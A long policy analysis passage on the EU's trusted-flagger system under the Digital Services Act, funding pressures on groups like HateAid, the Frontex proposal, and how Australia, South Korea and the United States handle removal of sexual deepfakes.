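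Both objected. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, called the bans unacceptable and said the DSA had no effect outside the EU, according to dpa's *Federal Government* (2025). The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said Washington doesn't decide the rules for Europe's digital space. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the measures intimidation, and the Commission threatened to retaliate. Germany had given von Hodenberg its Order of Merit two months earlier.

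The measure HateAid described is a travel ban that doesn't freeze anyone's bank account, so its practical effects are narrower than the common label "sanctions" suggests, though not trivial. HateAid's directors could not have flown to New York in March 2026 for SWGfL's yearly summit on intimate image abuse, which brought together survivor advocates, policymakers and technology companies. Ballon was still working under the bans in August, when she discussed them in an interview with the Austrian broadcaster Ö1, according to its programme note, *Kampf gegen Hass im Netz* (2026).

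The ban put Ahmed at greater risk because he lives in the United States, though a federal judge temporarily barred officials from detaining him. The ban didn't silence his organisation, which a month later published its estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had produced.

The effect on funding is uncertain. Some people give more to an organisation under attack, but an American foundation, or a European bank with business in the United States, might become more cautious about one whose directors are on a State Department list. HateAid's 2026 accounts should show whether either effect was large.

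### Germany's cuts in 2026

While German ministers were defending HateAid abroad, the family ministry was preparing to end the programme strand that funded one of HateAid's projects. The strand was part of "Demokratie leben!" ("Live democracy!"), which the family minister, Karin Prien of the conservative CDU, said in March 2026 she would overhaul. The programme was spending €191 million a year, and Prien let its existing grants run out at the end of 2026, according to Siegmund-Schultze's *Auf Linie bringen* (2026) in the left-wing newspaper Junge Welt. The SPD-Fraktion's *Demokratie braucht starke Partner* (2026), a statement by the CDU's coalition partner, called this a structural change of course and named HateAid among the organisations concerned.

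The Bundestag's *Förderung von HateAid* (2026), a parliamentary notice from September, confirms that the current project grant for HateAid, a trusted flagger, ends on 31 December 2026.

The grant ends because of the overhaul, not the budget cut that followed in November. Projects in one of the two closing strands had an overall funding period of January 2025 to December 2032, according to a grant list published by the transparency site FragDenStaat. They will have been funded for two of those eight years.

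On 12 November, the Bundestag's budget committee cut about €20 million from the programme. Many projects received rejections the next day, according to *Demokratie leben!: Human Rights Watch kritisiert Kürzungen des Bundes* (2026) in MiGAZIN, a German news site on migration. Projects responded by demanding €50 million more, as Litschko (2026) reported in *Nach Kürzungen bei Priens Bundesprogramm*. Human Rights Watch's *Germany* (2026) urged the government and parliament to release extra money before the final budget vote, due on 27 November. Parliament does not seem to have done so, since Biselli (2026), in *Die Woche, in der zivilgesellschaftliche Projekte um ihre Existenz ringen*, still put the loss at around €20 million on 28 November. A few days later, Zapf (2026) wrote in *Gekürzt wird besonders bei der Zivilgesellschaft* that the 2027 budget also cut development aid, most sharply for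 non-governmental organisations.

Twenty million is roughly a tenth of the programme, so most of the money remains. The ministry's decision to give the money to different projects matters more to an established group. The new priorities favour work against antisemitism over work against racism and right-wing extremism, according to MiGAZIN's *Demokratie leben* (2026).

The government's critics think it is punishing organisations it dislikes. In February 2025, the day after a federal election, the CDU and its sister party sent the previous government 551 questions about the political neutrality of publicly funded groups. Prien later wrote to her party's MPs about a broad check of the programme by the domestic intelligence service, according to Green MPs whose questions appear in the Bundesregierung's *Umstrukturierung des Bundesprogramms „Demokratie Leben!“* (2026). Augustin (2026) reported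 in *Exklusiv* that a senior official at her ministry personally struck from the grant list an anti-disinformation project by Correctiv, an investigative newsroom named in the 551 questions. The same newspaper reported that a foundation close to the CDU got a grant although independent reviewers had given its project a low priority.

Prien denies the connection. She said she had thought the 551 questions were a mistake, and that critical institutions belong in the programme. An elected government may also change what it pays for. Human Rights Watch accepts that no organisation has a right to state money, but argues that organisations have a right to fair access and that governments must not use grants to punish criticism. The report about the official is the strongest evidence for the critics, because it concerns one project and a named organisation. The change in priorities is weaker evidence,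 since a minister could favour work against antisemitism for its own sake.

HateAid can probably absorb the loss, but a small service may not. Biselli gives the example of Lola für Demokratie, which runs a contact point for people targeted by organised misogyny. It supports people whose private details have been published online, advises them on digital security and keeps a record of cases, mostly with three part-time posts. If those three people leave, the clients lose the counsellors who know their history, and the record of cases stops.

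The Bundesfamilienministerium has opened a new funding strand for online projects from 2027 to 2030. Its call for applications, *Förderaufruf für Projekte in der Programmebene „Digitaler Raum“*, describes the programme's purpose as democracy education and preventing extremism. Advising a woman whose ex-partner posted a fake nude of her fits neither purpose, unless the application presents the abuse as a form of extremism. An organisation that needs money might therefore start to prefer victims whose attackers had political motives. No funding result for HateAid appears to be public.

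### American aid cuts and helplines abroad

Groups in poorer countries often depended on foreign aid from the United States, which cut it deeply in 2025. Emanuel (2026) reports in *The gutting of foreign aid has hurt shelters for women and children* that Lisseth, who founded some of the first women's shelters in Honduras, lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in funding. She first cut medical care, psychological support and legal services, and then turned away more than a hundred women and children in a year.

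Lisseth let Emanuel use only her middle name because she feared that she might lose future funding if she spoke out. Few organisations discuss this pressure on the record, for the same reason. The State Department told Emanuel that it had continued lifesaving help for women and children without supporting what it called radical ideologies.

Emanuel also cites a UN report from October 2025, which found that over 40% of organisations working on violence against women had closed or shrunk substantially within a year because of funding cuts. The figure covers shelters and clinics as well as phone lines, and isn't limited to American cuts, so it doesn't measure how many victims of sexual deepfakes lost a helpline. But someone whose images are being used to threaten her may need a place to stay and a lawyer more urgently than she needs the images taken down, and the same organisation often provided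 all three.

The United States also funded internet freedom work, including digital security help for activists and journalists. Much of this money passed through the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit that offers emergency help to people under digital attack. In March 2025 the government agency that funds it tried to end its grant, but backed down after the fund sued. A helpline that depends on such grants still has to pay wages during a dispute, and may lose its only analyst even if the money eventually arrives.

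Britain's Foreign Office is supporting SWGfL's pilot with groups in Pakistan, Nigeria and elsewhere. The groups get useful training and shared tools, but these don't replace funding for salaries.

### Can a flagger take money from platforms?

The DSA requires trusted flaggers to be independent of every online platform, but neither the EU nor the German regulator pays them. The flaggers interviewed by Sekwenz and colleagues complained about this lack of funding. Platforms are among the few organisations with both the money to pay them and a direct interest in good reports.

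National regulators can be strict about money from platforms, as one of those interviewees found, but the Commission's draft guidelines are more lenient. They describe financial support from platforms as "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence, according to Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations that welcomes the wording. The Commission probably included this because some applicants take such money.

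Euroconsumers wants regulators to ask for funding details only when there are concrete signs that an applicant can't act impartially. It has an interest in this, since it counts partnerships with companies, including platforms, among its normal tools. It argues that organisations with access to companies learn about new harms earlier, and that regulators should look at an organisation's governance and decisions. Those points are reasonable, but when an organisation loses independence, the result is usually something it doesn't do, such as filing a complaint, and a regulator won't see concrete signs of that.

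SWGfL built StopNCII.org with Meta, and the tool works because a company that owns two of the largest platforms took part from the start. SWGfL's Revenge Porn Helpline also reports pictures to Meta's platforms every week. Nothing suggests that the helpline treats Meta leniently, but a victim might reasonably want to know about the relationship.

A flagger could easily add a line to its yearly report showing how much each platform paid it. Readers could then see whether a flagger that takes money from one company reports that company less often than similar flaggers do. A difference would prove little by itself, because the company might have fewer illegal posts in that flagger's field, but it would give journalists and regulators a place to start asking questions.

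### Where else could the money come from?

A levy would make platforms pay for this work without letting them choose who receives the money or withdraw it from a charity that criticises them. The government would charge each large platform according to its size, and an independent body would distribute the funds. Britain did something similar with gambling in April 2025, when a compulsory levy replaced the voluntary contributions that betting companies had made towards research and treatment.

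The sums needn't be large. Trusted flaggers send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to Euroconsumers, and paying each of the EU's 90 flaggers €500,000 a year would cost €45 million. But somebody has to appoint the body that distributes the money, and a government could use those appointments to reward its friends. A levy on large platforms would also collect nothing from the small pornography sites that ignore notices, though their victims need the most help. And the US government, which already treats the DSA as an attack on American companies, would probably object.

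The EU already charges very large platforms a yearly fee under the DSA, so it has a way to collect money for this work. That fee covers the Commission's supervision costs, and lawmakers would have to change the regulation before the fee could fund anyone else. It is also capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss can owe nothing. Companies have challenged even the present fee, and Meta and TikTok won a case in September 2025 over how the Commission had set the method for calculating it.

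Fines could bring in much more. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, enough to fund HateAid for about 21 years at its 2025 level of spending. But fines are irregular, and companies can delay them for years with appeals, so an organisation couldn't rely on one to pay a counsellor's salary. Funding flaggers from fines would also give them a financial interest in platforms being found guilty, while regulators rely on them for some of their evidence. Companies' lawyers would point this out in every case. Putting all fines into one fund that pays flaggers a fixed amount each year would weaken this incentive but not remove it.

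HateAid supports a law that would allow long-term, structural public funding based on need, planned into the federal budget years ahead, according to the Lobbyregister's *Einführung des Demokratiefördergesetzes zur nachhaltigen Finanzierung der Zivilgesellschaft* (2026). German governments have promised such a law for several years. Long-term funding would suit casework best, because victims' cases can outlast a one-year grant, and staff whose contracts end in December start looking for other work in the summer.

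The projects that were meant to run until 2032 show that a plan doesn't guarantee funding. A future parliament can change a funding law too, but it has to do so openly and by a vote, which is harder than letting grants expire. Some on the left also argue against more state money. A recent debate in the weekly Jungle World included criticism of left-wing groups for making themselves dependent on the state. One contributor accepted the criticism but thought it missed the political purpose of the cuts.

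A levy that funds grants of five years or more would protect an organisation from its platforms and from a change of minister better than any other single option. It would help groups outside rich countries less, which would need a share of the money even though no platform pays tax or levies on their account.

### When the victim pays

Some firms charge victims. In June 2026 the Revenge Porn Helpline published a statement of concern about services that appear to charge for help removing intimate images.

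The helpline removes images for free, so a victim in Britain who pays a firm to do it may be paying for an email that she or the helpline could have sent. A firm has no more power over a pornography site than a charity has. The victim is likely to be frightened and in a hurry, which makes it hard to judge a price, and a firm that charges by the month or by the picture earns more when pictures keep coming back. She may have to give her images and identity documents to another company she knows nothing about, and an offer to remove pictures for money could come from the person who posted them.

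Paying a firm sometimes makes sense. People who sell intimate pictures of themselves may need someone to look for pirated copies every day, and can treat the fee as a business cost. They also often own the copyright, and when researchers tested both kinds of report on X, copyright reports got much faster results than nudity reports. A woman in a deepfake usually doesn't own the generated picture, so the firm can't promise her the same results.

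The Revenge Porn Helpline's objection to charging is strongest where a free service can take the case. In a country without one, a ban on charging would leave a victim to find the copies and write the takedown notices herself.

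## Is it right to give selected groups privileged access?

Sekwenz and colleagues summarise three common views of trusted flagging that the legal scholars Naomi Appelman and Paddy Leerssen described in 2022. Some see it as a source of expertise that also gives a voice to groups platforms used to ignore. Others see it as unaccountable public and private power. Others see it as a show, in which platforms appear to include outsiders but keep control of every decision.

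Each reading fits some cases. A charity that has spoken to the woman shown in a fake nude knows that she didn't consent, which a moderator can't tell from the picture. Frontex, the EU border agency, could use the same status to get posts about migration deleted with little public scrutiny. A flagger who has to fit a legal argument into 200 characters may well feel that the process is just for show. Appelman and Leerssen note that schemes differ in their legal basis, how much privilege they give and when the flagger enters the process, so an objection to one scheme may not apply to another.

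### Can a state censor through flaggers?

In most democracies, a government that wants a post deleted needs a law, and often a judge. It could try to avoid both by having a friendly organisation report the post, because the deletion would then be a private company's decision. Jacob van de Kerkhof, a legal scholar who has studied flagging in the Netherlands, calls this "censorship-by-proxy", according to Sekwenz and colleagues. He worries most about public authorities that act as flaggers, and wants clearer legal limits on what they may report.

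The US government applies the argument to charities too, and used it to justify its entry bans on HateAid's directors. *Germany's HateAid sanctioned by the U.S. State Department*, a post on networkaffects, a blog that welcomed the bans, notes that the German justice ministry gave HateAid €1,033,786 for a project from 2020 to 2022. The blogger, who runs a non-profit that profiles what it calls the German censorship network, thinks HateAid's priority is protecting officials from criticism.

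HateAid sometimes takes a politician's side, as it did when it supported Renate Künast, a Green member of parliament, in court over vulgar insults on Facebook. But Künast had to persuade judges, and she lost at first and went as far as the Federal Constitutional Court. The grant shows that the state paid for some of HateAid's work, but not that an official ever chose a post for it to report. By HateAid's count, 85% of its notices in 2025 came from its work with victims. Still, a charity that depends on a ministry might report the minister's critics more readily than the minister's supporters, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

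Digital rights groups are much less worried about charities than about police forces and ministries. In July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, and ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, commented on the Commission's draft guidelines. In their *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026), they ask regulators to generally refuse trusted flagger status to law enforcement and to look critically at applicants too close to government. They also ask the Commission to recognise the role of non-governmental groups and protect them from abusive campaigns.

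Governments can also put pressure on flaggers. Jahangir and colleagues warned in 2024 that regulators could silence independent organisations by misusing their power to revoke trusted flagger status.

### Frontex and paragraph 31

On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new law for Frontex. It would create an Online Monitoring and Response Centre to watch public posts about unauthorised crossings, smuggling, violence at borders and the disruption of border infrastructure. According to Jahangir, the centre would also watch for disinformation, although false posts about migration are often legal. Frontex would report illegal posts to platforms and seek trusted-flagger status. It could also ask national authorities to order a platform to remove a post under Article 9 of the DSA or hand over information about a user under Article 10.

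A volunteer on Lesbos might post a video of guards pushing a boat back out to sea, along with a phone number for legal help, and Frontex might report it as assistance to smugglers. If a charity had sent that notice, the platform could refuse it and expect a complaint at worst. Refusing Frontex may bring a removal order and a demand for the volunteer's details, so deleting the video is easier. The volunteer then loses the protections that come with an order, which must name the authority, cite the law that the post breaks and explain how to challenge the order.

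Paragraph 31 of the Commission's draft guidelines is meant to prevent this confusion. Under it, national authorities with the power to order removals "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". Authorities without that power can qualify, and so can sufficiently autonomous departments that lack it. In the example of good practice, a regulator turns down a market surveillance authority because platforms couldn't tell in which capacity it was acting. In the example of poor practice, a platform treats notices from an autonomous department as orders, although the department can't issue any.

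Frontex arguably falls outside the letter of the paragraph, since it is an EU agency and could only ask for orders, but the reason for the rule still applies to it. The second example shows that the Commission expects platforms to mistake notices for orders even when the sender cannot issue orders. Jahangir reports that Asha Allen, who heads the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, says the proposal goes against the Commission's own draft.

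On 17 November, EFF and 27 other organisations asked the European Commission to withdraw its plan to give Frontex trusted flagger status (Gullo, 2026, *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*). They argue in their letter that platforms will inevitably treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders". "Inevitably" is too strong, because platforms do refuse trusted flaggers, but Frontex would have a formal role in requesting orders, which no present flagger has.

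The European Commission argues that the proposal respects the difference between a notice and an order. Its standard account of the system, in *Trusted flaggers under DSA*, is that flaggers only notify platforms, which alone are responsible for the decision. It also says it needs the centre because smugglers coordinate crossings on social media. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that Frontex would have to apply like anyone else, but that she expected regulators to approve it for its "special expertise".

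The Commission has a good case on smugglers' adverts. Even Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the European Parliament who opposes the plan, says removing them is legitimate. But Frontex could already report an advert with an ordinary notice, and the EU's police agency Europol has referred illegal content to platforms for years without being a trusted flagger. The Commission hasn't explained why faster review of adverts requires monitoring disinformation too. Virkkunen's prediction also makes it harder for a regulator to refuse Frontex's application. Frontex is based in Warsaw, so it would presumably apply to Poland's coordinator, who would know what the commissioner responsible for the DSA expects.

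Similar plans have failed before. Frontex dropped a 2019 tender for social media monitoring after criticism over privacy. That year, the EU's data protection supervisor also banned such monitoring by the EU asylum agency, according to *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026) by Protect Not Surveil, a campaign against surveillance of migrants. The new proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

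Platforms' own rules also provide a way around the courts. The *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers*, from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and human-rights groups, repeats the alliance's concern about governments flagging content under a company's terms of service. Platforms recorded most of the posts they removed after HateAid's reports as breaches of their own rules, and they could do the same with posts Frontex reports. Those posts would then disappear worldwide without anyone having to show that they broke a law.

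### Who answers when a flagger is wrong?

More than a hundred experts told the Commission that flaggers operate without transparency or democratic oversight, according to The European Conservative's *Rethink the Digital Services Act, Over 100 Experts Tell Brussels*. In their letter, they also say that fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover push platforms to "censor first, ask later".

Platforms are fined for breaching the DSA, and properly examining a notice and then rejecting it is not a breach. Liability probably puts more pressure on platforms to remove posts, because ignoring a clear notice about an illegal post can get a platform sued, while deleting a lawful one usually has no consequences for it. This is true of anyone's notice, but it is harder for a platform to claim that the illegality wasn't obvious when an accredited expert has explained it.

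EFF and ARTICLE 19 want the guidelines to acknowledge that platforms may check a trusted flagger's claims less thoroughly. They also object to a draft passage suggesting that a platform could use such a notice to identify the content as illegal in other member states. An insult that is a crime in Germany may be lawful in the Netherlands, so a German group's notice is a poor guide to what Dutch users should be allowed to read.

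The Commission replies that flaggers must publish yearly reports and can lose their status. Platforms also often reject flaggers' reports, as X did with most of those e-Enfance made in 2025. These rejections are good evidence that platforms don't delete whatever flaggers report, but they don't show whether the posts that were removed were illegal. Flaggers also have their own checks. One organisation that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed has two people assess every item, and HateAid uses a lawyer.

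The yearly reports are a weak check on accuracy because they mostly count notices. A reader can learn that a group reported 144 insults on Facebook, but not whether a judge would have agreed about each one. According to Media Diversity Institute's *Trusted flaggers raise a red flag*, 21 organisations that already flagged for platforms described their work as diligent while lawmakers were negotiating the DSA, and asked for the reporting obligations to be removed because they feared these would keep non-profits out. Their worry about the workload was reasonable, but without the reports the public would know almost nothing about what flaggers do. A regulator could have an outside lawyer check a random sample of each group's notices, which would be less work for the group than more paperwork.

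### What can the person whose post disappeared do?

A man in Bremen posts a meme that calls a minister a crook. A trusted flagger reports it as a criminal insult, and the platform deletes it.

When a platform restricts a user's post, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must say what it restricted and where, which law or rule the post broke, whether it acted on a notice, and whether it used automated tools. The statement normally doesn't name whoever sent the notice, so the user may never learn that a trusted flagger was involved. That secrecy protects a woman who reports deepfakes her ex-partner made of her, but a public body like Frontex doesn't need the same protection. The Commission could recommend that platforms always name public authorities that send notices.

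He can then use the same complaint system and out-of-court dispute bodies as a flagger whose notice the platform refused. Software alone may not decide his complaint, and the platform must restore the post if he gives good enough reasons. A dispute body charges him little or nothing, but its decision can take months and doesn't bind the platform, so a meme about an election could return after the vote. He can also sue the platform, and Article 54 lets him claim compensation if a breach of the DSA caused him a loss, but the DSA gives him no claim against the flagger.

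Article 86 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users authorise a non-profit to act on their behalf if its aims include making companies follow the DSA. Platforms must give priority to complaints from such organisations. A free-speech group could therefore get its requests to restore posts reviewed faster, without a regulator's accreditation. This is a good answer to the objection that only people who want posts deleted get privileged access, provided that such groups have the staff to file complaints.

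The man can also tell the regulator that the flagger was careless, though a group won't lose its status over a single mistake. Platforms must also warn anyone who frequently sends obviously unfounded notices, then temporarily stop processing notices from them if they continue. Small platforms are exempt from the rules on complaints, dispute bodies and trusted flaggers, but they must still give him a statement of reasons.

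Nobody appears to have published how often platforms restore posts they removed after a trusted flagger's notice. The DSA requires platforms to publish the number of notices from trusted flaggers and, separately, the number of decisions they reversed after complaints. It doesn't require them to report how many of those reversals followed a trusted flagger's notice, so a platform could reverse half of these removals without the public finding out.

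The only evidence on this in the interviews by Sekwenz and colleagues is one flagger's anecdote that platforms had taken down some big pages three times and were now restoring them for the fourth time. The flagger saw this as bad actors exploiting the complaint system, but it is just as possible that the platforms had removed the pages wrongly. Either way, uploaders with large accounts can evidently get decisions reversed.

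### Do victims without an organisation wait longer?

Giving trusted flaggers priority barely delays anyone else, because they send about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive. If an ordinary notice waits 24 hours, reviewing trusted flaggers' notices first adds about a minute and a half. Even if each of their notices took ten times as long to review, the extra wait would be under 15 minutes.

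The more serious unfairness is in who gets access to the faster queue. Sekwenz and colleagues expect some causes, especially those of under-represented communities, to remain without a flagger because becoming one takes unpaid time and skill. They also fear that people will assume the DSA has already solved the problem for these communities. One interviewee knew of organisations that didn't apply because the role didn't pay. Jahangir and colleagues add that the large groups and companies that can afford to apply may not represent the rest of civil society.

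Safety concerns also keep some groups from becoming trusted flaggers. The EU publishes a list of its trusted flaggers, and Jahangir and colleagues warn that people could target an LGBTI helpline for reporting hate speech. The groups whose clients face the most threats may therefore have the best reason to stay off the list. Voluntary schemes may suit them better because these schemes can keep their members secret. EFF and ARTICLE 19 want the EU system to complement voluntary schemes, so that it doesn't sideline groups that lack trusted flagger status or are outside the EU.

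Abolishing priority access would make victims who are supported by an organisation wait longer, without noticeably helping other victims. It would be better to let more groups pass on other people's cases, as many of Meta's partners already do, and to improve the ordinary reporting form.

### Are flaggers doing the platforms' work for free?

One trusted flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that the system felt like a way for platforms to "externalize the responsibility" for illegal content while making huge profits from what users post. Another described the risk that a platform's lawyers would attack its evidence in court, saying "we're making ourselves vulnerable, working for free".

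Preparing notices is a lot of work for a charity. At 60 to 75 minutes each, the 1,946 notices that e-Enfance sent in 2025 would have taken about 1,950 to 2,430 hours, more than one full-time job. A large platform could easily pay for that, but the charity would then depend on the company it reports.

The 21 flagging groups gave the other side in their statement on the DSA, saying that flagging mostly complemented their core work of defending human rights and supporting people harmed online. A helpline whose client appears in a fake nude needs to write to the platform anyway, and priority handling makes its report more useful. The complaint is much stronger for groups that search for illegal posts all day, since a platform could hire people to do that.

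However, if platforms had to find all illegal material themselves, they would scan far more of what people write and probably delete more of it by mistake, which would harm free expression. The DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post, and EFF and ARTICLE 19 defend that ban. As long as it stands, people outside the platforms have to find some of the illegal material.

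### Do the objections weigh equally for deepfakes and political speech?

Even Brussels Signal's *Brussels is finishing its censorship machine* (2026), an opinion piece against the DSA, accepts that terrorist propaganda and child sexual abuse material must come down quickly, though it asks "what else comes down with it". It doesn't mention sexual deepfakes of adults, but they are much closer to those two categories than to political argument.

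| | Sexual deepfake of a private person | Disputed post about politics or migration |
|---|---|---|
| What decides whether it is illegal | Mostly whether she consented | Context, wording and national law |
| What a flagger may know that a moderator doesn't | Her answer | A legal opinion that others may dispute |
| Cost of leaving it up for a week | More people see and copy it | Often small, but large for a call to violence |
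| Cost of wrongly removing it for a week | Usually small | Possibly the whole point of posting it |
| Who might want it gone for bad reasons | Few people | Officials, parties, opponents |

The arguments about censorship and accountability are therefore much weaker for deepfakes, as long as the flagger has heard from the person in the picture. A flagger who searches pornography sites without contacting anyone can't know whether the people shown consented, and might reduce the income of a performer who sells altered pictures of herself. A crude nude caricature of a president is also a hard case, because it is political speech that may fit the definition of a sexual deepfake.

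The arguments about unequal access and unpaid work matter more for deepfakes. Deepfake victims have the strongest case for priority because a week's delay does them lasting harm, yet only eight of the 71 flaggers listed in April had declared cyber violence against women as a field.

Regulators could ask for more evidence of impartiality from groups that report political speech than from those that report intimate images. Article 22 sets the same three conditions for both, but lets regulators judge how much proof is enough.

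One organisation may do both kinds of work. Most of HateAid's notices to Facebook in 2025 were about insults, while its 103 notices to pornography sites were all about deepfakes and other intimate images. Article 22 provides for revoking a group's status but doesn't mention withdrawing it for a single field. If a regulator revoked HateAid's status over its judgement of insults, the women in those images would lose their priority too.

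## Could a state service or a direct legal right do the job instead?

A government that doesn't want to give private groups privileged access could do their work itself, as Australia and South Korea do for victims of sexual deepfakes. It could also let victims demand removal by a deadline without a charity's help, as the United States does, or require platforms to block copies of images they already know about, as Britain is starting to do.

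### Australia: a regulator that takes cases

A woman in Sydney who finds a fake nude of herself can report it to the eSafety Commissioner, the government's online safety regulator. eSafety usually asks the platform informally first. If that fails, it can order the platform, the hosting company or the person who posted the picture to remove it, normally within 24 hours. It can also ask a court to fine anyone who refuses. No helpline or trusted flagger can issue such orders. Australian law also treats a picture of a woman without the religious clothing she always wears in public as an intimate image, so eSafety could order the removal of pictures of women without their hijabs, which Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline can only ask platforms to take down.

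The power is much weaker against someone abroad. Anthony Rotondo posted deepfakes of prominent Australian women on a site called MrDeepFakes. While living overseas, he ignored a removal notice, saying it meant nothing to him because he wasn't an Australian resident. eSafety could act against him once he came back. In September 2025, nearly two years after eSafety sued, the Federal Court fined him A$343,500. The site had closed that May because a company it relied on stopped serving it, not because a regulator shut it down.

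eSafety has put its success rate for removing intimate images at up to 98%. This is its own figure, as the Revenge Porn Helpline's 94% is. It is also busy with a different kind of case. In 2025 it received more than 3,300 reports of sexual extortion, 86% of them from men and boys, according to eSafety's *Swipe right for sextortion* (2026). More than 2,000 complaints came in the second half of the year, eSafety reported, so the number probably rose by about half between January and December. The British helpline had 1,059 such cases in a country with more than twice as many people. It doesn't take children's cases, which accounts for some of the gap, but a regulator is probably also easier to find than a charity.

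In mid-2025 eSafety said that reports from under-18s about altered intimate images, including deepfakes, had more than doubled in 18 months. Sciberras's *Deepfake abuse of underage Australians doubles, sparking national warning from eSafety Chief* presented this as a doubling in the sharing of such images. Part of the rise may come from more teenagers knowing where to report.

Public bodies also turn people away. eSafety runs a separate scheme for serious online abuse of adults, which mostly concerns threats and harassment, not intimate images. eSafety's *LOG 164 Document Set* (2026) shows that complaints to that scheme rose from 2,644 in 2022–23 to 3,642 in 2024–25, while the number of times eSafety notified a platform about a complaint fell from 601 to 219, or from 23% of complaints to 6%. The law sets a high threshold for this kind of abuse, so many of the other complaints may not have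 qualified. The people who made them still needed advice from somebody else.

eSafety relies on charities for information too. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), a set of briefing papers, mentions reporting by experts such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation in connection with its questions to X and xAI about Grok.

### South Korea: a helpline inside the state

South Korea's Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center works like a very large helpline. The gender equality ministry set it up in 2018, and a public institute runs it. The staff counsel victims, search for copies of their images, ask sites to delete them, and refer victims to lawyers, doctors and the police, all for free. If a site refuses, they can ask the state body that reviews online content to have the page blocked inside South Korea. The government may bill the perpetrator, if identified, for the cost of the deletion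 work.

In 2024 the Korean centre helped 10,305 people, according to the ministry, and its staff dealt with about 300,000 deletions, or 29 per person. Cases of synthetic or edited sexual images rose from 423 in 2023 to 1,384 in 2024. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline counted 58 reports of shared deepfakes in 2024. Over 90% of the Korean victims of such images were in their teens or twenties, while the British service refers under-18s elsewhere, so the two figures cover different age ranges.

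The Korean numbers still help explain why so few British victims come forward. In August 2024, Korean media reported that men and boys were trading fake nudes of classmates, teachers and soldiers in Telegram groups, many of them organised by school. Lists of the schools circulated, and girls searched for images of themselves. The jump in Korean reports fits Mortimer's explanation that most victims don't know about the images, since many Korean victims probably learned about theirs from the news. It also suggests that reports could rise quickly in Britain after a similar scandal, even if nobody made more images.

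A non-profit, the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, was helping victims before the state opened its own service. A state service is also exposed to politics. Yoon Suk Yeol won the presidency in 2022 after promising to abolish the ministry behind the state service, though parliament never approved the abolition.

Malta's social policy ministry announced a dedicated phone line for victims of image-based sexual abuse in September 2026, according to The Malta Independent's *Helpline 1779 launched for victims of revenge porn* (2026). A phone line is the cheap part of the Korean model. It gives callers advice, but a state adviser without staff to pursue deletions or a regulator to block sites is in the same position as a charity worker.

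### The United States: 48 hours

Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her Texas school made fake nudes of her from her Instagram photos and shared them on Snapchat. Her family tried for months to get them taken down, and Snapchat removed them only after US Senator Ted Cruz's office called the company. Cruz then introduced the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Under the Act, victims should be able to get such images removed without a senator's help.

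She sends the platform a signed request that identifies the picture, states in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication, and gives her contact details. Someone she authorises, such as a parent, a lawyer or a charity, can send it for her. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and any known identical copies, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The rule covers deepfakes as well as real photographs. It applies to most websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Unlike the EU's rule on trusted flaggers, the Act doesn't exempt small companies, so it reaches many of the forums where men swap fake nudes. But the duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, so Berry would have needed a new request for each new fake.

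The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the deadline on 19 May 2026. It opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them (FTC, 2026). The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request is one violation, a platform that ignored a hundred could face penalties of up to $5.3 million.

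The week before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites. It does not appear to have announced a penalty against any platform by early December. That is not very surprising after six months, but nobody yet knows what will happen to a site that refuses to comply.

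A complaint to the FTC also doesn't remove the picture. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) describes complaints as a way to keep platforms accountable. The agency may use a woman's complaint in a case against the company a year later. The Act doesn't let her sue the platform herself.

The most serious criticism of the Act came partly from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' organisation that runs an American helpline and had campaigned for years to make sharing intimate images without consent a federal crime. It welcomed the criminal part of the Act but opposed the takedown rule, warning that the rule was easy to misuse and could hurt victims. Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation made a similar argument.

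Suppose a mayor wants an embarrassing but lawful photo of himself at a beach party taken down, so he files a request declaring that it is an intimate image. If a moderator leaves it up and has misjudged it, the company could be fined. If she removes it in good faith, the Act protects the company from being sued over the removal. The Act gives the person who posted the photo no right to a counter-notice, as American copyright law does. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too, saying that nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, but he appoints the FTC's leadership.

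Platforms do have an incentive to delete before checking, but there don't seem to be any public figures on how many requests have been false, and the Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many they receive or refuse. A charity could reduce the risk of false requests by checking a client's story before it files for her. The deadline also helps only someone who knows about it and can find the links. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a local news site's reprint of the agency's advice, links to the British tool StopNCII.org.

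Some victims pay for help. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, a company that the FTC (2026) accuses of misleading sextortion victims into believing it would identify the criminals and stop the attacks. A legal deadline for platforms didn't remove the demand for such services, partly because victims have no post to report until the blackmailer publishes something.

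### Britain: blocking the copies

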